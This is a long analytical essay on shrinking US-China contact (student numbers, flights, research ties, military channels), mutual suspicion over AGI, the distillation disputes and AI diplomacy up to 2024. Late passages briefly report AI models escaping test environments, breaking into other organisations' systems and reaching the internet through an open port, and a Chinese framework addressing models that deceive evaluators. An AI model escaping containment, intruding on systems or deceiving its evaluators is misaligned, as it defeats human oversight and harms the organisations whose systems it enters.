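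Close calls are also hard to assess because nobody can observe whether a different decision would have led to war. Even a complete set of Soviet documents would not show what a Soviet pilot or commander would have done if Perroots had recommended an alert. Miles warns, more practically, that historians misjudged the episode because they relied on one defector and one side's files. In the rivalry between the United States and China, both sides' files are still mostly closed.

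## How much contact between the United States and China remains

Students, tourists and business people still travel between China and the United States in large numbers. Figures from governments, universities and airlines show that this ordinary contact has fallen since 2019 by between about a third and 85%, depending on the measure.

### Students

The best-known student figures come from Open Doors, an annual survey that the non-profit Institute of International Education runs with the State Department. The table's figures up to 2024/25 come from Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026). The latest figure comes from the November 2026 release, as reported in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (Childs, 2026).

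| Academic year | Chinese students in the US | Americans studying in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 369,548 | 11,639 |
| 2019/20 | 372,532 | 2,481 |
| 2020/21 | 317,299 | 382 |
| 2021/22 | 290,086 | 211 |
| 2022/23 | 289,526 | 469 |
| 2023/24 | 277,398 | 1,749 |
| 2024/25 | 265,919 | – |
| 2025/26 | 254,458 | – |

The number of Chinese students in the United States is 32% below its peak. The number of American students in China was 85% lower in 2023/24 than in 2018/19, and *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), by a working group of the US-China Education Trust, estimates that it is still under 2,000 a year.

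The Straits Times' *Should young Americans study in China?* warns that the two columns measure different things. The Chinese column includes graduates who have stayed on to work under Optional Practical Training (OPT), 61,545 of them in the latest year. The American column covers students who earned credit for study abroad, some of them on short courses. That may be why the American ambassador gave lower numbers, which AmCham China (2024) reports as 350 Americans enrolled in mainland China in 2022–23 and about 800 a year later.

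The fall in Chinese students is also uneven. An article on the Chinese site Huxiu, *中国赴美留学少了一半* ("Chinese Study in the US Has Halved", 2026), analyzes the 2026 data and finds that undergraduate numbers have halved from their peak, while graduate numbers are down only 17%. About 59,000 students, 23.3% of the Chinese total, now study mathematics or computing. The group most likely to work on AI has therefore shrunk by less than the headline figure.

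Short visits, however, have increased. In 2023 Xi Jinping invited 50,000 young Americans to China over five years, and Xinhua's *Chinese initiative gives fresh momentum to China-U.S. youth exchanges* (2026) reports that China reached the target two and a half years early. In September 2026 he invited another 100,000, according to Business Standard's *Xi Jinping invites 100,000 young Americans for exchanges, study in China*. These are mainly introductory trips of one to three weeks. If the average is two weeks, 50,000 visitors spend about as much time in China in total as 6,700 students on a 15-week semester. But two weeks is rarely long enough to learn to read Chinese policy documents, and USCET expects no direct effect on the supply of specialists in the short or medium term.

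### Flights

Before 2020, each country's airlines could fly more than 150 round trips a week between the United States and China, according to The Straits Times' *US airlines oppose China's bid to add more flights*. Until August 2023 they could fly only 12. Air Freight News' *US-China flights approved to double under government agreement* describes an increase to 24 that autumn, and AirlineGeeks' *New Wave of U.S.-China Routes* describes a later increase from 70 to 100 for both countries combined. The limit was still around 50 for each country in September 2026.

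Some press comparisons overstate the drop in flights. The NZ Herald compares 50 flights with 325 before the pandemic, a fall to less than a sixth. But 50 is the limit for one country's airlines, while 325 appears to cover both countries' airlines. Counting both countries' limits gives 100 flights, about 31% of the earlier number. ChinaTravelNews' *China-US flights remain scarce* (2025) puts the recovery at a similar level, below 30%.

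Even the corrected figure overstates the loss of contact, because people can also take connecting flights. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of passengers flying non-stop from China to the United States fell by 74%, but the number of Chinese visitors fell by only 45%, according to AirInsight's analysis of US government data.

Flights are scarce partly for reasons that have little to do with mistrust between Washington and Beijing. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States closed its airspace to Russian aircraft, and Russia did the same to American ones. Chinese airlines can still take the shorter route over Russia on eight of their flights, which U.S. airlines call unfair. The U.S. airlines' industry group opposed more flights when Xi raised the idea in September 2026.

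Demand for flights is harder to judge. A United Airlines executive told The Points Guy that it was down dramatically from 2019, and he also blamed the closed airspace. But AirlineGeeks found too few seats to meet demand, and reported that Chinese airlines were using all the new flights they were allowed while American airlines were not yet doing so. Both could be right, since demand can fall sharply and still exceed what the limit allows.

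### Joint research and AI conferences

A joint paper usually requires its authors to agree on data and methods over months of work, so it is evidence of much closer contact than a visit. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the United States and China produced more joint AI papers than any other pair of countries between 2010 and 2021. The number of these papers roughly quadrupled over that period but barely grew in the final year. Papers appear long after a collaboration starts, so the effects of a political change take time to show up in these counts. The counts also include papers by people who work in the same office in California and list a second post in Beijing.

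In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which in American usage include AI. The agreement covers cooperation between government bodies, so university researchers can still write papers together.

Some limits on contact affect very few people but matter a great deal for frontier AI. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the US government might detain them as bargaining chips. Visa trouble keeps others away, and was one reason the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025.

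A few hundred absent researchers would not noticeably change the student or flight totals. But Barnett's argument suggests that scientists might learn something from who has stopped attending, and that would be harder if Beijing discouraged all its leading researchers from travelling, because one person's absence would no longer be informative.

### Pandemic or policy

About 70% of the fall in Chinese student numbers took place in the first two years after the 2019/20 peak, when the pandemic disrupted travel everywhere. In May 2020 President Trump also barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which aims to put civilian technology to military use. The order exempted undergraduates, but the percentage fall in their numbers has been about three times that of graduate students. The order therefore can't explain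 most of the decline, although it may have kept out many of the people best placed to do advanced research.

The pandemic is also a poor explanation for the decline in Chinese students after 2022. International graduate enrolment as a whole rebounded, but the number of Chinese students kept falling, by just over 4% in each of the last three years. Possible causes include American restrictions, cost, and other countries' efforts to recruit the same students.

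The visa measures of 2025 have had little visible effect so far on the total number of Chinese students in the United States. In May 2025 the State Department suspended student visa interviews, and it later resumed them with wider screening of applicants' social media, according to UA.News' *Number of new international students in the US falls by 18%*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively". But the Chinese total fell no faster that year than in the two years before. It responds slowly because most of the students it counts had arrived earlier. The number of new students from all countries, which responds sooner, dropped by 18%.

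Preliminary figures for autumn 2026 are worse. Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* reports that international enrolment fell by 9% across 809 surveyed colleges. Of the colleges that reported a decline, 88% blamed the visa process and 70% blamed travel restrictions. These are administrators' explanations and cover students from every country, so they are weak evidence about China in particular.

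President Trump said in September 2025 that he hoped for more Chinese students. His administration has since tried to limit student stays to four years, but a federal judge blocked the rule in September 2026. It has also proposed charging colleges up to $100,000 for each graduate they recommend for Optional Practical Training (OPT).

Policy and politics have clearly mattered more for Americans studying in China. Their number had already fallen from around 15,000 in 2011–12, according to VOA, to under 12,000 before the pandemic. China then shut its borders, which explains the drop to 211. But American study abroad overall has recovered to more than 300,000 students a year, with record numbers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so students are avoiding mainland China, or can't get there, for reasons specific to it.

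USCET found such reasons on both sides. Washington has suspended or closed several programmes that paid for study in China, including the Fulbright and Boren fellowships. Trump ordered an end to Fulbright exchanges with China in July 2020 as part of his response to Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong, so the programme's closure only coincided with the pandemic. China has denied visas to some scholars because of what they study, and a few well-publicised exit bans, which stop people from leaving the country, have frightened parents and university administrators.

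Many students also believe that spending time in China will disqualify them from a security clearance, and therefore from a government career. Rosie Levine, USCET's executive director, told The PIE News that there is no "clear evidence" of this, but that many stay away out of caution. Many of the foreign policy professionals in Cerny and Truex's study had a similar fear.

### When the militaries stopped talking

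Governments can cut official contact much faster than they can cut student exchange. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between senior commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused, later saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military talks when they met in California in November 2023, fifteen months after China broke them off.

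The two militaries had a telephone link the whole time. The call failed because Beijing didn't want to take it, and better equipment wouldn't have changed that. American officials tend to see military talks as a safety device that should keep working whatever else happens. China treated them as something it could withdraw to show displeasure, so contact is most likely to stop just after an incident, when the Americans most want it. This is a discouraging precedent for the planned AI incident channel.

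In 2022, hostility between the United States and China came before the break in communication, as it had for physicists in 1939. A fall in the number of official meetings is therefore partly a result of hostility, not simply a cause of it.

The United States and China hold regular consultations on trade, finance, military communications and counter-narcotics, but USCET found no equivalent official channel for education. Universities mostly deal with visa problems and blocked research on their own.

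### From contact to knowledge

USCET's working group consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals in both countries. It expects that if the trend continues, the United States will face a critical shortage of specialists with experience inside China within a decade, as older specialists retire.

A simple calculation shows why such a shortage could take years to become obvious. Suppose that specialists work for 30 years, that a fixed share of the Americans who study in China become specialists, and that the number studying there drops to 15% of its old level and stays there. After ten years, the number of specialists relative to the old total would be

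$$\frac{20 + 10 \times 0.15}{30} \approx 0.72.$$

If the youngest third of the profession shrank by 85%, a government would count only a little over a quarter fewer China experts overall. But that youngest group should be running embassies and intelligence desks ten or twenty years later. David Moser, who lost his post as academic director of a study programme in China, made the same point to VOA when he spoke of a lost generation of future "China hands".

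The assumptions are probably too pessimistic. Students who go to China despite the obstacles are likely to be more committed than those who went in 2018, so a larger share may become specialists. Others learn Chinese in Taiwan, though USCET doubts that anyone can understand contemporary China without spending time there.

A country can have specialists and still misjudge its rival. USCET's evidence is mostly testimony, much of it from people who run exchanges or owe their careers to them. A more direct test would compare how well analysts who have spent years in China and analysts who have not predict what Beijing does. Jones's study of American students abroad measured how threatened they felt, not how much they knew about their hosts.

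Americans have much less contact with China than Chinese people have with the United States. In 2023/24 there were about 159 Chinese students in the United States for every American studying in China, compared with 32 in 2018/19. Even allowing for the different definitions behind these counts, the Chinese government can draw on far more people who have lived in the rival country than the US government can. Chinese leaders may not listen to them, however, and studying at an American university does not teach someone what the White House intends.

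### The case for restriction

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues in its report on Chinese students that foreign students strengthen American innovation, but only with clear and enforceable safeguards. It warns that the United States risks training engineers and weapons designers for the Chinese military without tighter visa screening, more transparency from universities and better protection of technology.

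Without breaking any law, a student can learn machine learning in an ordinary American course, return to China and join a military laboratory. Because so much of AI is dual-use, it is hard to say which courses would be safe. The committee's worry is therefore reasonable, but student totals can't show the size of the problem, which depends on how many graduates return to China and whom they work for.

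Many Chinese graduates don't return home, at least at first. The 61,545 on OPT are using their training in the United States. The proposed fee would make that harder. *赴美留学生正在减少* ("Fewer Students Are Going to the US", ifeng, 2026) reports that 95% of colleges in the autumn survey said international students would probably consider other countries if OPT disappeared. By the committee's own reasoning, training Chinese engineers and then sending them home is close to the worst policy.

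Espionage is a separate risk, and it affects Americans in China too. USCET, which wants more exchange, acknowledges that Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students there and recruited them in a few documented cases, but it reports that incidents affecting American students and scholars are extremely rare. Even so, a single recruit who later joins an American agency could do serious damage. That is a good reason to brief students before they leave and to question them carefully when they apply for a security clearance, but a weaker reason to keep them all at home.

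Isaac Stone Fish, whose firm assesses companies' exposure to China, told The Straits Times that tighter controls on speech and information have changed the balance of risks since he lived there. Kevin Chen, a researcher in Singapore, expects Beijing to use the trips it pays for to win sympathy, but still thinks the students benefit overall. He suggests that American funding would ease the concern, but Washington has withdrawn much of that funding.

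Some restrictions are hard to defend on security grounds. Rules that universities wrote to protect science and engineering now hamper historians and political scientists, and laws in some states have led public universities to stop ordering books and datasets from China. Buying a Chinese book gives away no American technology, and analysts who can't get it know less about China. The American political scientist Rush Doshi and Levine argue that a country which stops training people to read such sources is "hardly more secure and is substantially less capable" of competing.

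As a compromise, USCET proposes giving the humanities and social sciences more freedom than riskier technical fields. That would help replace the retiring China specialists, but it would do much less for AI. An American who wants to know how a Chinese laboratory tests its models has to spend time with its engineers, and the security case for restricting contact is strongest in technical fields like theirs.

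## What each side believes about the other's AI plans

Few engineers move between American and Chinese AI laboratories, so officials in both countries judge each other's AI plans mostly from published plans, speeches and their existing views of the other government. Some Americans suspect that China is secretly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at any intellectual task. Chinese officials and state media often treat American safety proposals as attempts to hold China back.

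### Does China want AGI?

The question matters so much in Washington because of what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. People who hold it expect AI to take over most of the work of improving AI at some point. They think even a small lead would then keep growing, and the leader could use it to build weapons that disarm everyone else. They therefore find a Chinese AGI programme far more alarming than a Chinese lead in factory robots.

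The doctrine has had some influence on policy. The Wire China reported that the wish to beat China to AGI was one motive for the Biden administration's export controls on chips. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

Chinese government plans put much more weight on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a "penetration rate" of 70% in key sectors by 2027, although the United States Studies Centre in Sydney notes that the plan gives no way to measure this. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* describes a meeting between Premier Li Qiang and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek. The contributor argues that if Liang hoped to win Li over to AGI, he seems to have heard only more talk of applications.

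Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, draws the opposite conclusion from some of the same evidence. It argues that the AI Plus plan and an industry ministry meeting tied frontier models to milestones running to 2035, and that Beijing expects AGI and applications to reinforce each other. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke pointed out that the plan never mentions AGI or chips, but said the government still understands the importance of both. Analysts can therefore cite the omission to support either view.

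Translation also causes confusion. The five-year plan of March 2026 has a short clause about exploring ways to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) translates this as AGI and calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention it. But in a forum discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant says the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and cites an argument that "general-purpose AI" is the better translation. "General-purpose AI" could include chatbots already on sale. Talking to the people who drafted the plan could clarify which meaning they intended, unless they left the phrase vague on purpose.

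Work on AGI and work on applications may also partly overlap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that China is funding several possible routes to AGI. Some leading Chinese scientists think the most promising is "embodied" AI, which learns from constant contact with the physical world. If they are right, a warehouse robot is both an application and a piece of AGI research. Chinese companies also have their own aims, and Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the firms explicitly aiming for superintelligence.

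So it is hard to argue that nobody in China wants AGI. These texts contain no evidence of a state-run crash programme, but a secret one would not appear in a published plan.

### Three American accounts

In May 2026, shortly before President Trump visited China, the Los Angeles Times asked several Americans who follow or have taken part in AI diplomacy what they thought Beijing was doing.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, said belief in AGI runs so deep in the American AI community that "people can't believe China isn't focused on this, as well". He said they wonder whether China's talk of applications is a cover for "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere", but he did not endorse the suspicion himself. The newspaper reported, however, that most insiders believe Beijing's guidance to companies reflects its real intentions.

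Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese were "not as AGI-pilled" as the Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. He thought this was why they had found American worries about loss of control rather abstract.

Daniel Remler led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and was in Geneva for the 2024 talks. He doubts that Beijing is uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He thinks China is behind because it can't keep up. Heads of leading Chinese laboratories have complained openly about their shortage of computing power, and some have said they may never catch their American competitors. Sheehan also pointed to a shortage of money. Investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion, compared with about $20 billion for leading Chinese developers with public listings.

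Sullivan's and Remler's accounts are currently hard to tell apart, because a government that doesn't want AGI would publish much the same plans as one that lacks the chips to build it. If chips became plentiful and Sullivan is right, Chinese companies would mostly use the extra chips to run more applications, while Remler would expect the best laboratories to train larger models as soon as they could. American sales of H200 chips might have offered a partial test. But MERICS, a German institute that studies China, observes that Xi showed little enthusiasm for those sales, and suggests that he puts self-reliance first. His response is therefore weak evidence about how much Beijing wants AGI.

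All these people have reasons to slant their accounts. Sullivan shared responsibility for the talks that went badly in Geneva, and it is more comfortable for him to blame China's failure to see the danger than a poor American approach. Remler wants American negotiators to be wary, and his reading of China supports that advice. Chinese laboratory heads may really be short of chips, but saying so also helps them ask Beijing for money and Washington for looser controls. The Los Angeles Times warns that Chinese negotiators have won concessions before by pleading weakness.

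### How silence becomes evidence of a secret

The suspicion that Sheehan describes shows how a worst-case assumption can form without anyone making an obvious mistake in logic.

Suppose an American analyst considers three possibilities: China has an open state programme to build AGI, it has a hidden one, or it has none. She then learns that there is no open programme and that Chinese officials say they are concentrating on applications. She has to drop the first possibility and divide its probability between the other two, in proportion to the probabilities she gave them before. The table shows this calculation for two analysts, with invented numbers.

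| | Open programme | Hidden programme | No programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A, before | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Analyst A, after | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Analyst B, before | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Analyst B, after | 0% | 67% | 33% |

Both analysts started with a 10% probability of a hidden programme and saw the same evidence. Analyst B now thinks a hidden programme is twice as likely as none, although she has learned nothing that points to one. She reached this conclusion because she was nearly certain at the start that China must want AGI. If she holds the dominance doctrine, a government that ignores AGI seems to her to be making an absurd mistake, and she finds it easier to believe its officials are lying. This is the mirror imaging that Abbe warns about.

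Analyst B's suspicion should fade if nothing turns up. If a hidden programme has a 30% chance each year of being exposed, perhaps by a defector or an unexplained order for chips, her estimate that one exists would fall from 67% to 41% after three quiet years. It would fall below 1/6, the point at which the government in the earlier worked example stopped racing, after seven.

But she may decide that a programme hidden in the mountains would never leak. Quiet years are then just as likely with a programme as without one, and her estimate stays at 67% for good. If she also treats every Chinese reassurance as part of the cover story, nothing Beijing says or refrains from doing would change her mind. Since being unprepared for a real programme would be much worse than a false alarm, officials who listen to her may plan for the hidden programme even if they think her estimate is far too high.

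The suspicion deserves to be taken seriously, because the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme behind civilian science. It becomes unreasonable when an analyst can't name anything she would expect to see if she were wrong.

Large data centres with no known customer would be a warning sign of a push for AGI, because training frontier models takes a great many chips and a lot of electricity. So would a wave of Chinese researchers who stopped publishing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) caution that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. They nevertheless see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Leading Chinese researchers have reportedly been advised to avoid the United States,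 which is slight evidence to the contrary, though fear of arrest could also explain the advice.

Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, so this conclusion suits them. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that "US-associated actors" have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter rules. Rendall and colleagues worry that the story could come true, because China may feel compelled to race if it sees the United States doing so.

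Better contact could correct some of this belief. Engineers who met their Chinese colleagues regularly would know more about what those colleagues were working on and what they lacked. They could not show that the mountains were empty, and photographs and trade records would probably be more useful for that. If Remler is right that Chinese laboratories would compete for AGI if they had the means, the belief is also less mistaken. There would then be a real conflict of interest, which meetings would only make clearer.

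### DeepSeek and the distillation accusations

American estimates of what Chinese developers could do rose sharply in early 2025. On 20 January, DeepSeek, a company backed by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a cheap, open-source model that could compete with the leading American chatbots. Technology shares fell around the world and DeepSeek's app reportedly became the most downloaded free app in the United States, according to *China urges against drawing 'ideological lines' in AI development* in the Pakistani newspaper The Nation. The Los Angeles Times reports that Chinese progress since then has exceeded American expectations.

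DeepSeek gave its model away, so concealment does not explain this surprise well. American observers seem to have underestimated a private company that was making little effort to hide, and closer contact with Chinese engineers might have prevented that. The surprise could still strengthen the suspicion of a secret programme, because an analyst who had missed DeepSeek had reason to wonder what else she had missed and to be less reassured by China's shortage of chips.

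Chinese officials had different events to interpret. The week before R1 came out, the Biden administration published a rule that capped AI chip exports to most countries and kept the block on sales to China, as Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported at the time. After the release, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan told public employees not to use DeepSeek. Vice President JD Vance then told a summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda. The Foreign Ministry replied that China opposed "drawing ideological lines". Governments can have ordinary security reasons for keeping a foreign chatbot off their staff's computers, but someone in Beijing who already believed the United States was trying to contain China would have seen these events as confirmation.

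In an April 2026 memo, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. It added that those responsible were deliberately stripping out safety protections. It did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing any of this. A day later, Zhou (2026) reported in China Daily's *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* that the White House had accused "China" of stealing intellectual property. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims "utterly groundless", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). An official in regular contact with Beijing could at least have explained that the memo was about companies.

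The accusations grew sharper in September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly described Chinese developers' efforts as "aggressive, malicious" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry answered that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wanted a monopoly. Distillation is common, but the American complaint was about distilling other companies' models without permission.

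Americans believe distillation partly explains how Chinese developers with few chips stay close to the leaders. That could be reassuring, since a company that depends on copying can't easily get ahead. But some US officials worry that China may not need comparable computing power if it can take the results.

Part of this dispute is about facts. American developers have records of who queried their models and how. They could show some of these records to Chinese officials, but doing so might reveal how they catch offenders. Even if both governments accepted the facts, the commercial conflict would remain, because Chinese developers gain from cheap access to discoveries their competitors paid for.

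### Safety proposals as containment

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". His account is secondhand, and he had reason to blame the Chinese side for his diplomats' difficulties. But Chinese officials and commentators said something similar themselves in September 2026.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI developers to slow down. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also wanted democracies to keep their lead over China by refusing to sell it powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping unauthorised distillation and guarding models against theft. He expected these measures, if done well, to widen the American lead considerably within three to five years, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义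 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* ("China Responds to AI 'Slowdown' Calls by Urging Multilateralism").

UDN's *狠踩大陸AI發展？* ("Stamping Hard on Mainland AI?"), from Taiwan, gives Amodei's reason, which is that if democracies held back and China later broke its side of the bargain, China might become strong enough to dominate the world. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and Amodei sees the lead as protection against it. To Beijing, however, a slowdown that leaves the United States further ahead looks much like a deliberate plan to extend the American lead.

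Two days after the essay appeared, a Reuters reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the calls to slow down and the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, points out that Guo objected to the framing but took no position on any method of pacing. On 15 September, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), Guo said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and that no single country or company could solve the problem alone. Beijing had still not accepted or ruled out a slower pace.

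State media were harsher. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true purpose was to curb Chinese AI, as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* quotes a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, which said that American "control" of AI meant making China accept an order partly defined by American companies. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had pointed to Anthropic's advertisements for "geopolitical analysts" who would brief government officials. These outlets all answer to the party or the state, so their agreement probably reflects the official line, but it is weak evidence of how many Chinese people believe it.

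The belief is partly correct, because Amodei had openly stated the aim of staying ahead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if the United States wanted China's help while restricting its access to computing power.

The mistake in this belief is treating the safety concern as a pretext, or as a plan that Washington and the companies share. President Trump rejected the slowdown and called the efforts behind it a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. If American leaders were using safety concerns against China, he would be expected to do so too.

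Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's measures can have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property, but that they become competition policy once people judge them by whether they slow China's progress. By that standard, protecting models from theft is easier to defend on security grounds than banning chip sales to one country. Any thief might misuse a stolen model, whereas supporters of the chip ban measure its success by how far that country falls behind. More contact could help officials distinguish between American proposals in this way, but it would not make the chip ban any more acceptable in Beijing.

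### What Chinese regulators worry about

On the day of Guo's first reply, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third version of its AI safety framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released", 2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped draft it under the guidance of the internet regulator. Earlier versions came out in 2024 and 2025, so the third was very unlikely to be a response to an essay published two days before it.

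The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better ones. It asks whether the speed and direction of this process might exceed what people can foresee and control. According to Zhao, the framework also covers models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training. The framework is guidance without legal force, and it does not include Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators have a right to stay inside a laboratory.

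American officials would recognise most of those concerns, but they might be surprised that the drafters count supply chains cut by other countries' export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's Chilling AI Risk Warning"), a Korean commentary, singles out this entry. So when Chinese negotiators bring up chips in a meeting about safety, they may not think they are changing the subject.

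The framework is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese officials find loss of control too abstract to worry about. Sullivan was mainly describing attitudes from 2024, and later events may have changed them. In the summer of 2026 American developers disclosed that their models had escaped tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Seoul Shinmun's *키미도 탈출… AI 보안 '죄수의 딜레마' 갇힌 미중* ("Kimi Escapes Too") cites an August Reuters report that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, had got onto the internet during an American company's test through a port that had been left open. The model did not hack anything. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, warned about models that bypass test environments and attack real systems. Her warning closely matches the American developers' disclosures. Published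 incident reports may have impressed her colleagues more than any diplomat did, although the committee had already listed loss of control as a risk a year earlier.

The framework is limited evidence that the concern is sincere, because publishing guidance costs little and the text, which is in Chinese and English, was written partly for foreign readers. China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which would be better evidence because Chinese developers would have to spend money to meet it. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. His organisation works on cooperation between the two countries, so he has some stake in that judgement, but the framework supports his view.

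Better contact seems most likely to help here, because neither government gains from an AI system that nobody controls. Sheehan has proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would strengthen its own safeguards and the two would share some testing methods and information about new threats. They could also agree on how to test for dangers to both, such as a model's ability to deliberately evade human control. Each government could do most of this while suspecting the other's motives.

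Deliberate use of AI by the other government is a harder subject. On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in an essay that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger the computer systems behind China's essential services, according to Outlook India. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Chinese officials feared Mythos as an offensive weapon. Chen's ministry gains influence when people take such threats seriously, much as the US Air Force gained from fears of a missile gap. But these models can find software weaknesses very quickly, and Chinese officials can't see what American agencies do with them. Anthropic could tell them who has access to Mythos and what rules those users follow. It could not promise that the United States would never use such a model against China, and Chen would have little reason to believe an American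 official who did.

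## The official talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, American and Chinese officials have had some chances to raise these suspicions in person. They held AI talks in Geneva in 2024 and in New York in 2026, and their presidents discussed AI at several summits. The governments have published little about these meetings, and most of the detailed accounts come from Americans.

### Woodside and Geneva

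President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems. Neither government announced an agenda or a date, and officials did not meet until 14 May 2024, in Geneva.

Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese one. That fits Singer's description of American technical experts facing Chinese foreign-policy officials. The choice of the North America department also suggests that Beijing saw AI as another issue in its relations with the United States, alongside Taiwan and tariffs. The ministry's arms control department would have been a more natural choice if Beijing had mainly wanted to discuss AI's dangers.

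The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced models. They had ruled out in advance negotiating export controls, but by Singer's account the Chinese had come to seek relief from those controls. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions.

The governments issued no joint statement after the Geneva talks, and the Biden administration never got a second round. Americans who call the talks a failure can cite both facts, but they disagree about the cause. Sullivan points to Chinese doubts about loss of control, and Singer points to mismatched aims.

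These explanations call for different remedies. More engineers might have helped if the Chinese delegation didn't understand the American concerns, but not if it had instructions to ask for chips. If Chinese leaders understood the risk but thought it remote, they needed evidence like the incident reports of 2026. The timing was also poor, because the United States was six months from a presidential election and Beijing had little reason to make concessions to an administration that might soon be gone.

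Calling the first meeting a failure may be too harsh. American officials had played down expectations, and two delegations that have never discussed a subject may need one meeting just to find out how differently they see it.

### Did Geneva lead to Lima?

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A more favorable view of the Geneva talks is that they helped make this statement possible. The timing fits, since the talks took place only six months earlier under the same US administration, and officials who had already met would have found it easier to agree on a text.

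But less than two weeks before Geneva, an American arms control official had already publicly urged China and Russia to make the same pledge. And if both governments already favoured the policy, as MacCarthy and Schonander say, the talks had little left to change. At most, the Americans may have learned from the talks that nuclear weapons were one of the few AI subjects they could discuss with China without the discussion stalling over chips. Neither government has published a record that would settle the matter.

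The Lima statement is somewhat informative, even though neither government had to give anything up to make it. A leader who wants to keep the nuclear decision for himself has no reason to lie about it, so each side could reasonably believe the other. However, the statement covers only the final decision. A president could make that decision himself based on a false warning from an AI system, and both governments would still have kept their word.

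### Two versions of each agreement

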